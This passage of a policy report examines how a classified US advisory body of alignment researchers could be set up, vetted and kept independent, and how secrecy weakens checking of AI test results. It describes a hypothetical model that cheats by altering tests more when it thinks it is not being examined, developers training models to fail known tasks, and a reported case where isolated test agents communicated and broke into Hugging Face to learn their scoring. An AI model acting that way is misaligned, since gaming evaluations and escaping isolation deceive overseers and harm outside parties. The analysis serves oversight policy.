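The host could prevent much of this without naming any sources, either by telling the advisers which reports have a common origin or by having an official who knows the sources check the advisers' reasoning. Either step would still reveal a little, for instance that two agencies had access to the same person, and the agencies might object. But without such help, even advisers who were very good at alignment could produce estimates that were wrong by a factor of two.

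Their expertise would help mainly by lowering the 20 per cent false-alarm rate. Suppose a researcher noticed a detail in the first report that a real incident would produce 60 per cent of the time, but a theft or a drill only 5 per cent of the time. There would then be 60 true cases and 45 false ones, so that single report would raise the chance of a real incident to 57 per cent. She would learn more from that detail than from a second independent report. But nobody has reliable figures of this kind for loss of control, and a researcher who guessed them badly would get a precise but worthless answer.

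### Overstating a rival's progress

The main objection to relying on intelligence agencies is that they tend to overstate what rivals can do, and so encourage their own side to race. The best-known case is the missile gap. In August 1958, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within two or three years of deploying its first. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. By September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, had consistently given higher estimates of the Soviet force than the Army and Navy.

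In its Annual Threat Assessment of March, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and wrote that China aims to replace the United States as the world leader by 2030. It cited China's talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships as evidence of the country's progress in spreading the use of AI. It also wrote that people must keep control of the machines, but the assessment's section on AI does not discuss how Chinese laboratories test their models or whether they have had accidents. The published text would therefore be of little use to an alignment adviser, though classified versions may contain more.

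These are goals and resources, and Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues that Americans too often mistake both for achievements. She is criticising the wider American debate, not the intelligence agencies in particular. She cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She also says that only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, so Chinese and American laboratories train largely on the same material. People in Washington keep saying that China is catching up, she notes, but tests of general ability have consistently put Chinese models months behind.

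The distillation advisory can be read as evidence for or against the objection that other countries would simply go ahead if the United States slowed down. If copying American models is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, then they are less capable on their own than their products suggest, and an American slowdown would leave them with less to copy. Yet CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, presented the same facts as a warning that distillation threatens "to close the gap". An alignment body would need to ask which conclusion the evidence supports, because officials may notice only the one that suits their policy.

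However, outsiders without access may do even worse. In 1958 the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that the Soviet Union would have 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1961, twice the agencies' figure of 500. President Eisenhower had seen photographs from U-2 spy planes and doubted that the United States was behind, but he could not explain why without revealing the flights. Secret photographs eventually corrected the error. The agencies sometimes underestimate foreign progress too. In 1949 the CIA thought that mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

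This reply is convincing for hidden accidents, about which outsiders would have little but rumours, but much less so for the abilities of released models. Anyone can now download a leading Chinese model and measure it, whereas nobody outside government could count Soviet missiles in 1958. An agency that disagreed with the public results would have to explain why. It could say that the laboratory had something better in reserve. That might be true, but people believed something similar about Soviet missiles before satellites found so few of them.

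Alignment researchers would bring their own bias. After years of worrying about loss of control, they may see it in a report of an ordinary network failure, just as Air Force officers saw missiles. If such a mistake persuaded officials that a Chinese laboratory could not control its models, some would take it as a reason for both countries to slow down, and others as a reason for the United States to develop advanced AI first.

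## Legal form, membership and security clearances

Before alignment researchers can question secret reports about foreign laboratories, the advisory body has to be created and its members need security clearances. How officials do this affects how independent the body can be and who will want to join it.

### Statute, order, charter or contract

Congress can create an advisory body by statute. This is slow, but only another statute can abolish the body. Congress created one for the NSA in December 2004. The U.S. Code's *National Security Agency Emerging Technologies Panel* establishes a standing panel to advise the agency's director on new science and technology, encryption "and other topics". Its members report directly to the director, who appoints them. A director who disliked the panel's advice cannot abolish it, but could appoint more agreeable members or ignore what they wrote.

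A president can create a body by executive order in a day, and a successor can revoke the order just as quickly. A body created this way also normally expires after two years unless someone renews it. Renewal can be a formality, as in September 2023, when President Biden extended 37 committees with a single order, but a president can also let a committee expire by leaving it out of such an order.

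An agency charter is the easiest legal form to undo. The Intelligence Science Board had one, and a new DNI ended the board within months of taking office. In 1993 President Clinton ordered every agency to abolish at least a third of the advisory committees that no statute required.

An agency can also pay an outside institution to assemble the experts, as JASON's sponsors do. The institution can look for other customers, so the group may survive a dispute with one of them. But a sponsor that wants to get rid of the group only has to let the contract lapse.

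### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 covers almost any panel or task force that a federal agency establishes or uses to get advice. The main exception is a group made up entirely of federal employees. The Act's text is in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023).

An agency head who wants to create a new advisory committee must consult the General Services Administration and publish a notice in the Federal Register. The committee cannot meet until the agency head and the relevant committees of Congress have received its charter, which states its purpose, expected cost and number of meetings. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view, and neither the appointing official nor any special interest may inappropriately influence its advice. For an alignment body, balance could mean appointing both people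 who think loss of control of AI is likely and people who think it far-fetched.

Meetings are open by default. The agency announces them in advance, anyone may attend or submit a statement, and the public can inspect the committee's papers unless the Freedom of Information Act protects them. The agency head can close all or part of a meeting by giving written reasons, on grounds set out in the Government in the Sunshine Act. These include properly classified information and companies' trade secrets, so a committee under FACA can still discuss a secret benchmark or an unreleased model in a closed meeting. A committee that closes meetings must publish a summary of its activities at least once a year.

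FACA does more for openness than for independence. A federal official must approve and attend every meeting, and may adjourn it. For most committees the official must also approve the agenda, so the host agency could keep awkward questions off it, much as ODNI could block the Intelligence Science Board's studies. Committees that advise the president do not need approval for their agendas. Within a year of such a committee's public report, the president or a delegate must tell Congress what the government proposes to do about it, or why it will do nothing. An alignment body that advised the president could therefore learn how the government responded to its advice, at least when the advice was public.

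### Which hosts are exempt

FACA does not apply to any committee that the CIA establishes or uses. An ODNI committee is exempt only if the DNI determines that it cannot comply "for reasons of national security". Congress added the ODNI exemption in October 2010, too late to affect the Intelligence Science Board.

Exempt committees still face some oversight. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of establishment of advisory committee*, the DNI and the CIA director must tell the congressional intelligence committees whenever either creates an advisory committee, describe its subject and list its members. The DNI must also explain any decision to exempt a committee from FACA.

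FACA has no general exemption for the NSA or the rest of the Defense Department. A new alignment panel there would have to comply unless Congress exempted it, as it exempted the NSA's Emerging Technologies Panel. The quickest way to get a secret panel at the NSA would therefore be to appoint alignment researchers to that panel, whose remit is easily broad enough to include their work. The rule about notifying Congress names only the DNI and the CIA director, so it would not cover these appointments, although the NSA has a general duty to keep the intelligence committees informed of its activities.

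Even if a panel at the NSA were subject to FACA, the agency's lawyers could use section 6 of the *National Security Agency Act of 1959* to withhold much of what FACA would otherwise make public. Under that section, no law requires disclosure of the agency's organisation, functions or activities, or of its employees' names.

| Where the body sits | Does FACA apply? | Who must learn of it |
|---|---|---|
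| CIA | No | Intelligence committees |
| ODNI | Yes, unless the DNI exempts the body | The public, or only the intelligence committees if exempt |
| NSA, new panel | Yes, unless Congress exempts the panel | The public, through the Federal Register |
| NSA, Emerging Technologies Panel | No | No specific rule for new members |
| Outside contractor | Usually not | Whoever the contract specifies |
| National Academies | Separate rules | The public |

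The hosts that can most easily arrange secret meetings have to disclose the least to the public. At the CIA, or on the NSA's existing panel, researchers could start reading intelligence without anyone outside government knowing they had been asked to advise. But that secrecy would prevent outsiders from objecting if most of the researchers came from one AI company or shared one view of the risk.

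Congress does not always choose secrecy for the intelligence agencies: in the U.S. Code's *Continued applicability of the Federal Advisory Committee Act*, it kept FACA in force for a Board of Visitors concerned with intelligence education. That board presumably needs fewer secrets than an alignment body would, but some of FACA's duties would still be easy for an alignment body to meet. Even a host exempt from FACA could publish the members' names and a yearly summary, and commit in the charter to a balanced membership.

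### Contractors and the National Academies

Work through a contractor usually falls outside FACA, because courts have read "established or utilized" narrowly. In *Byrd v. EPA* (1999), a federal appeals court held that FACA did not apply to a panel reviewing an Environmental Protection Agency paper on benzene, because a contractor had set up the panel and the agency did not manage or control it. A contractor's alignment group would therefore owe the public only what its contract required.

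Congress wrote separate rules for the National Academy of Sciences, a private institution that often advises the government. An agency may not use the advice of an Academy committee that the agency managed or controlled. The Academy must publish the committee members' names and biographies, invite comments on them, and disclose any unavoidable conflict of interest. It must also publish the final report, or a shortened version if the full one contains secrets.

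These rules protect independence better than FACA does, and an alignment body could copy them whatever its legal form. They would suit a long study of whether the classified benchmark works, but would be less suited to an urgent question about a foreign accident, because even choosing the members involves public notice and comment.

### One researcher's way in

Alignment researchers at AI companies cannot apply for security clearances on their own, even if they are US citizens. An agency has to nominate them, or a contractor with classified work has to sponsor them.

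For a security clearance, a scientist's citizenship matters more than their scientific record. A green card holder could at best get limited access to specified information, up to the secret level. Only US citizens can normally access compartmented intelligence, though the DNI can waive that rule when there is a compelling need. Being born in Canada does not disqualify a US citizen, but investigators will ask about relatives abroad and any foreign passport the person still uses.

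A candidate fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators check her answers against records and interview people who know her. Officials then decide whether to trust her, a stage called adjudication. The NSA normally also requires a polygraph test, and other agencies require one for some positions. Scientists dispute the test's accuracy.

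Getting a top-secret clearance takes months. According to the federal Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the fastest 90 per cent of cases in the high-risk category, which includes top-secret clearances, took an average of 148 days from start to finish in the first three months of 2026. That was down from 220 days in the summer of 2025, but still about twice the target of 75. The council expected about 146 days for the following quarter.

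The wait may be longer if a contractor sponsors her. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported an average of 243 days for top-secret clearances in industry:

- 20 days to start the case
- 97 days to investigate
- 126 days to adjudicate

This average includes the slowest cases, so it is not directly comparable with the council's. Neither figure is very reliable. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that 86 per cent of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate, a third by 20 per cent or more. A 20 per cent error in the council's figure would be about a month.

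Agencies let most new staff begin work after a quicker preliminary check, which took 24 days on average for high-risk positions in the spring of 2026. This helps an engineer who can start on unclassified work much more than it helps someone recruited to read classified material.

A member with a clearance still needs approval for each compartment. ODNI may have a small advantage as host because the DNI also sets vetting policy for everyone in national security positions and could make alignment researchers a priority.

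### Pay, shares and publication

An AI researcher who joins as a part-time government adviser can keep her company salary. But federal criminal law bars her from taking part in a particular matter that would directly affect her own finances, her spouse's or her employer's, unless an exemption applies or an official grants a waiver. Holdings of up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares are generally exempt, but a senior researcher may own far more, often in a company whose shares are not publicly traded.

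A panel member who works for an AI company would almost certainly have to leave the room when the panel judges whether that company's newest model conceals its aims, even though she may know more about the model than anyone else there. Excluding her from questions about her own company is not enough, because a harsh finding about a rival could help her employer win a contract. She could more safely advise on a general question, such as how to detect deliberate underperformance in any model.

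The agency could avoid most of these conflicts of interest by choosing academics, but fewer of them have worked with unreleased models. It could also hire, through a contractor, an adviser who has a conflict. The criminal rule covers government employees, so it would not normally apply to her, but she would still have the same conflict. The contract would need its own rules on recusal and disclosure.

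The limits on what a panel member can publish last for life. Before she reads compartmented intelligence, she signs an agreement to submit for review any writing that might draw on it, even after she leaves the panel. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had not submitted, although the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information.

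An alignment researcher may find it harder than the author of a spy memoir to tell what to submit for review. If she reads about a secret test in March and thinks of a better public test in June, she may not know whether the secret test gave her the idea. The agreement promises an answer within 30 working days, and that wait could easily make her miss a conference deadline. A cautious researcher might stop publishing on the subjects she advises about, which are probably the ones she knows best.

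### Who can serve

The citizenship rule excludes a large part of the field. Myers (2026), in *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States*, found that international students earned nearly 60 per cent of AI-related doctorates at US institutions in the last decade. This figure covers new graduates rather than all AI researchers, and some of those graduates have since left the country or become citizens.

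Other counts give different results. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) used a sample of authors from a leading AI conference in 2019. Of those working at American institutions, 31 per cent had taken their first degree in the United States and 27 per cent in China. A first degree suggests where someone grew up but does not show their current citizenship. EIG's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that holders of the H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, make up only 4.3 per cent of the AI workforce, but it counts a single type of visa across a much broader group of workers. The doctorate figures are the best guide to the people an alignment body would want to recruit, and they suggest that the rule excludes many of them for years, if not permanently.

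Citizens born abroad may also be reluctant to seek a clearance. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Some of these researchers would be eligible but might not want to give investigators a list of their relatives in China.

The clearance process also favours people who are already close to government. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), someone already vetted can move to another post within the Defense Department in about two days. An official in a hurry would naturally choose a former defence contractor who could start this week over a better alignment researcher who could not start for five months. Researchers who distrust the agencies, or who want to criticise government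 policy freely, may not apply.

The government has nevertheless kept strong cleared advisers in other sciences, including those in JASON and on the Intelligence Science Board. It has also let foreigners work on secret projects when it needed them badly enough. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen in December 1942, when he led the team that ran the first nuclear reactor as part of the atomic bomb project. Using foreign scientists also carried a real risk. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had become a British citizen, worked on the same project and gave its secrets to the Soviet Union.

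The comparison with physics is too favourable, because the Second World War brought a generation of physicists into secret work and the armed forces paid for much of their research afterwards, whereas alignment research has grown up largely in companies and small non-profit groups. Even so, the body needs perhaps a dozen members, and the doctoral graduates who were not international students would supply many more candidates than that. The clearance requirement is therefore unlikely to leave the body without able people, but those people may think alike, which is the greater danger.

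Foreign researchers could still help with unclassified work, but this too depends on policy. In June 2026, export controls on Anthropic barred foreign persons, including the company's own foreign staff, from using two of its models without a licence. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, reported that officials had earlier discussed banning foreign nationals from working on such models altogether, but the idea never appeared in a draft of the June executive order.

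Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) argues for a published system that vets foreign staff according to the risk of their particular work. President Trump's June memorandum already allows agencies to help willing companies with vetting. The proposed system would not let our researcher's Canadian colleague read an intercept, but he could design a test on a public model for her to run on a secret one.

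## What classification does to the checking of AI test results

Suppose a cleared researcher tests a secret AI model and reports that it behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. Such a claim is easy to get wrong, and classification makes mistakes harder to find.

### One claim in open science

Suppose the researcher makes the same claim about a public model. She gives the model 1,000 programming jobs, half of which look like an exam and half like ordinary work at a company. The model cheats by altering the tests instead of repairing the program on 20 of the 500 exam-like jobs (4 per cent) and 60 of the 500 ordinary ones (12 per cent). The gap is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. The standard error is roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

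She publishes the jobs, the scoring rule and the records of all 1,000 runs. A critic at another university reads the jobs and notices that the ordinary ones are harder, because she took them from real companies' untidy code. A model may cheat more when it is stuck, so the difficulty of the jobs could explain the gap. He repeats the experiment with a single set of jobs, adding or removing one sentence that mentions an exam. The model cheats 5 per cent of the time with the sentence and 8 per cent without it. With 500 runs of each kind, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

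A group with more computers then does 5,000 runs of each kind and gets 5 and 7 per cent. The effect is real, but only a quarter of the size the researcher first reported.

The word "believes" also needs checking, because a sentence about an exam might make the model more careful without the model recognising a test, just as "please double-check" might. Another reader searches the run records for cases where the model wrote that the job looked like a test, and finds less cheating in those. This supports the claim, although what a model writes about its reasoning is an imperfect guide to how it reached an answer. The researcher corrects her paper in response to these critics, whom she had not chosen and who did not need her permission.

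The records of a test run matter as much as the published method. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. According to him, a tester who checks only whether the booking is right can miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way.

### The same claim in a classified programme

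If the model, the jobs and the results are all secret, the steps fare differently:

| Step | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| The first team checks its own scoring and statistics | Survives |
| Other experts read the method and the run records | Shrinks to cleared colleagues with a need to know |
| A separate team repeats the experiment | Shrinks to teams with clearances, the model and enough computers |
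| Critics whom nobody chose suggest other explanations | Vanishes |
| The first team corrects its report | Survives, but the correction may not reach everyone who heard the claim |
| Outside researchers build on the result | Vanishes |

Losing the uninvited critics may do the most damage. If each reader has a 5 per cent chance of noticing that the ordinary jobs were harder, the chance that at least one reader notices falls from over 99 per cent with 100 readers to about 26 per cent with six cleared colleagues.

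This comparison overstates the scrutiny that open science provides, because many papers never get 100 attentive readers. It may also understate what a cleared advisory body would catch, because its members could spend a week on the run records. If that gave each of six members an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one did would be 88 per cent. But the chances may not be independent, since six people who learned to design tests in the same laboratory might all miss the same flaw. An advisory body can therefore replace a good part of the lost criticism if its members have the records, plenty of time and different backgrounds, but one that only hears a briefing would replace very little.

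Corrections may also fail to reach everyone who heard the original result. An official who read the first report might tell a senator that the model cheats three times as often when nobody is watching. The corrected report would go to the original distribution list, and the senator might never hear of it. Senator Warner's disputed remark about Mythos caused similar confusion, and no outsider can look up the test to see who was right.

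### The halt to CAISI's reports

Until June 2026, the main federal office for testing AI models could publish its findings. The Commerce Department renamed the office CAISI in June 2025 and gave it the job of leading "unclassified evaluations" of AI abilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISI published one such evaluation, of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model, on 1 May 2026.

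A week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The article, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. They also said CAISI was still testing models internally, and that some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. Other officials were upset with him because they thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

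Speaking on the record, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. In the remarks quoted, she neither confirmed nor explained the halt. The only reported reason for it, that the order was being implemented, comes from unnamed sources. That reason would suggest a temporary halt, but the order's 60-day deadline passed on 1 August, when the White House said that the new testing framework was complete.

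In a policy blueprint published in early June, OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the office was capable of sophisticated testing. OpenAI and other companies also made the case for CAISI to officials privately, according to the unnamed sources. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, worried instead that overzealous testing by any office could slow the release of new models.

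Republican Senator Ted Budd also took CAISI's side. In a letter of 26 June, his office asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products, and that open findings help the next researchers.

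The office was also losing its leaders. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed the move partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall, who led CAISI after him, resigned within months. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

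In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the office, by then called CAISSI, to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. An unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official said the Commerce Secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage the office. If that is right, the White House was involved before the president signed the order.

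On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP's sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute unwelcome findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

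The Associated Press also wrote that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, which is now slightly too broad. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on a CAISSI draft until 22 February. (Uplift usually means how much better people do a task with an AI system than without one.) As of December 2026, CAISSI still publishes advice on how to test models, but apparently not its assessments of particular models. In the example of the programming jobs, the office would be publishing a guide to designing fair comparisons while withholding the jobs and the percentages. Critics could help improve the guide without being able to tell whether the office had followed it.

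### The critics and the text of the order

Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, published the fullest criticism of the classified benchmark two weeks after the president signed the order. Hickok argues that academics, journalists and small AI companies will not know what the threshold for a covered frontier model is, how officials chose it or how consistently they apply it. Developers whose staff lack clearances may not even learn how their own models scored. She contrasts this with drug approval and car safety, where the government publishes its criteria and courts and independent experts can eventually examine the records. She also doubts that foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them.

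Some of this goes beyond the order's text in the Federal Register. Under the order's clause on sharing assessments, a developer without cleared staff could receive an unclassified account of its model's result, as could a university researcher. But officials only have to share what they consider appropriate, so Hickok's fear may still come true. Budd assumes in the letter that the NSA Director would decide, though the order does not make this clear.

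The order also creates a second barrier, separate from classification. When developers give the government early access to a model, the terms include confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. Officials could decide that a finding is harmless to national security and still be unable to publish it because it is confidential to the company. An alignment body would need permission from both the government and the company to publish such a finding.

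Hickok also writes that nobody can use freedom of information requests to get the benchmark's criteria or results. The order does not mention such requests, and the Freedom of Information Act still applies. But the Act exempts properly classified information, and Protect Democracy's experience with the related framework suggests that she was right about the likely outcome. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) reports that it sued four federal bodies on 1 September for records about the framework, including its legal basis and the names of the participating companies.

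The government refused to release the records at the end of October, despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, summarises the government's letter. Officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. One was the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. For it they cited three exemptions, covering classified information, information protected by another law, and privileged documents such as internal advice. The secrecy therefore now seems to cover the rules for taking part as well as the benchmark, although the list of exemptions does not show how much of the framework is classified.

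The Federation of American Scientists has tried to improve the checking without ending the secrecy. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it mainly objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. This is a reasonable reading of an ambiguous order, but it leaves out the other officials who help build the benchmark and those the director must consult.

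The Federation made two proposals in October:

- The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are organisations such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements.
- NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to a model.

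The research centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. In the example, a centre could rerun the programming jobs on its own computers, which a part-time advisory body probably could not do. But the centres depend on the agencies whose work they would be checking. The Federation counts their existing relationships with these agencies as an advantage, but the relationships that make the centres faster also make them less independent. Having a centre check the results would also use up some of the 30 days that the government has with a model.

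An alignment body could work well alongside such a centre. Its members could suggest that the harder jobs explained the gap, and the centre could run the comparison to settle it. Neither would restore criticism from people nobody selected. Publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners would help outsiders judge whether the selection was fair, but not whether the benchmark works.

### The case for secrecy

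A published test is easy to game. Suppose a benchmark has 200 hacking tasks and a model can solve 40 per cent of such tasks when it hasn't seen them before. If 50 of the tasks and their solutions have leaked into its training data, the model may solve all 50 of those and 60 of the other 150, for a score of 55 per cent. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the NSA Director would designate a model whose actual ability is below the threshold. A developer that wanted to avoid designation could train its model to fail the known tasks, and failing to designate a capable model would be the more dangerous error.

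Publication is especially likely to spoil tests of whether a model recognises a test. If the researcher publishes her exam-like jobs, open criticism would improve the test. But the next generation of models may be trained on those jobs and learn what such a test looks like, which would make her experiment less likely to work on the models that matter most.

This is a strong reason to keep test questions private, but a weak reason to classify them. A civilian office can restrict access to the questions, publish the method with a few retired examples, and let outside researchers inspect the rest under a nondisclosure agreement. Those researchers would not need a clearance, so the office could invite people who would never apply for one and foreign researchers who could not get one. The office could also publish old questions once it had replaced them.

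Test results can also be dangerous to publish, because a record of a model breaking into software may include working instructions for the break-in, and the flaw it used may not have been fixed yet. Hickok concedes that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Security researchers commonly wait to publish dangerous findings until the manufacturer has fixed the flaw, but some flaws take years to fix, and the NSA may know of some that it would like to keep secret for longer. Classifying the hacking tasks themselves therefore makes good sense.

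The argument is much less convincing for findings about behaviour. Knowing that a model cheats 2 percentage points less often when it sees signs of an exam does not help anyone break into a computer system. There are exceptions, such as a phrase that reliably switches off a model's good behaviour, but officials could withhold the phrase and publish the finding. In practice, they might classify the behavioural result simply because it came from the same test as the hacking result.

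Companies may also reveal more if they know that what they share will stay confidential. The order gives the government no power to demand an unreleased model or an admission that the model deceived the company's testers, and a company has little reason to volunteer either if the disclosure will soon be public.

OpenAI's support for CAISI, which used to publish its findings, is weak evidence against this argument. The assessments that Budd praised were of DeepSeek's models, and an American company can easily welcome unflattering reports about its Chinese competitors. Britain's AI Security Institute is a better test. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, each list several vulnerabilities the institute had discovered. American companies have continued to work with the institute, so some publication is clearly compatible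 with access.

The same documents list no vulnerabilities from CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing worth listing, since the British institute has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff. It may instead have told the companies about problems privately. Secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing which explanation is right. It is also a problem for CAISI, which cannot use its best work to argue for a larger budget.

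Governments can also share methods without sharing secrets. In July 2026, a network of public testing bodies from ten members, including the United States, completed its first guidance on good practice, which it then published, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network also talked with companies and civil society groups about unsolved problems in evaluating agents.

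A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers a different defence of the administration, arguing that officials are not hiding a good safety test because none exists yet. He is probably right about the science. But immature tests are the most likely to contain mistakes like the one with the harder programming jobs, so outside criticism could improve them the most.

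Secrecy may even harm the companies it protects. Five Democratic senators warned in August that customers may choose Chinese models if they see American ones as subject to a "black-box" government process. The senators asked the administration to explain its policy in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

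### The public investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation in late August, on the same day as OpenAI's report. METR reported that hundreds of agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages and joined the attack. It judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, not to steal the answers.

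Nobody had told the agents to attack the company, so their purpose is a question for alignment researchers. METR could be wrong about it, because inferring a purpose from thousands of messages takes judgement and the agents' written reasoning may not fully explain why they acted. But METR published its interpretation under its own name, so other researchers can challenge it and anyone can compare it with OpenAI's version.

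METR's independence was also limited, because it could hardly have studied the agents' reasoning without records that OpenAI held. The Associated Press notes that the large AI companies can restrict what outside evaluators see, or stop using them. A classified body inside the government might have been in a stronger position, because it could have compared OpenAI's records with the NSA's own information about the attack.

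Such a body could not have kept the attack itself secret, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. The agencies would probably have published something like their September advisory on distillation, with firm conclusions and practical advice for companies but no logs. A fuller report was possible, because the records belonged to private companies and did not start out as government secrets, and the Intelligence Science Board published its interrogation study under similar conditions. But most of that board's work stayed classified, so a detailed account within six weeks seems unlikely.

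The outcome would be worse if the same thing happened during the NSA's classified benchmarking and the agents broke only into another government network. With no outside victim to announce it, METR would not know there was anything to investigate. An alignment body might be the only group of independent researchers to learn of it. Its charter could require an unclassified account of every such incident by a fixed date, with the dangerous details in a classified annex, as the senators suggested for the administration's reply. The host would still decide what counted as dangerous, but it would have to justify each omission to the members, who would have read the whole report.

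## Four disputed technical claims and who was able to check them

Since 2001, US officials have argued over at least four technical claims whose evidence was partly secret. Enough information is now public to tell who could have checked each one. The claims concerned a random-number generator, a shipment of aluminium tubes, an unexplained illness and the lie detector. None involved AI, but officials had to decide which experts to believe when they could not show everyone the evidence. They face the same problem with a classified test of an AI model.

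### A random-number generator with a hidden weakness

Encryption needs random numbers. A browser that opens a secure connection picks secret keys at random, and anyone who can predict those keys can read the messages. In 2006 NIST, the civilian standards institute, approved four methods of producing random numbers, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA. By approving it, NIST in effect claimed that nobody could predict its output.

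The method relies on two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Points on the curve can be added together, and multiplying a point by a whole number means adding together that many copies of it. This multiplication is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible.

At each step the generator holds a secret number. It multiplies Q by this number and releases most of the result as its random output. It also multiplies P by the same number and uses that result to make its next secret number. This is safe only if nobody knows how P and Q are related.

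Suppose P is 5 times Q, and the generator's secret number is 7. The generator outputs 7Q and keeps 7P as its next secret. An eavesdropper who sees 7Q cannot work out the 7, but if she knows the 5, she can multiply 7Q by 5 to get 35Q, which equals 7P. She can then calculate everything the generator produces afterwards, including keys.

On the real curve the multiplier can have up to 78 digits. The generator also drops 16 bits of each output, so the eavesdropper has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, 32 bytes of output are enough, and computers often send that much unencrypted when they set up a secure connection. Whoever chose the constants could have picked a secret number and multiplied one point by it to get the other.

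NIST had published the method, so anyone could examine it. In August 2007, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, by two Microsoft employees, Shumow and Ferguson, showed that the multiplier must exist and that the standard did not explain where Q came from. Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* told a wider audience that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". Other specialists had noticed it earlier, at a meeting of a financial standards committee, but had not publicized it. Outsiders could not check whether anyone had kept the multiplier, because only the people who chose Q could know that.

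NIST left Dual_EC_DRBG in its standard for another six years. In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. That month the security company RSA, which had made the method the default in a toolkit for software developers, warned its customers against using it, according to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). NIST advised the public against using it that autumn and withdrew it in 2014.

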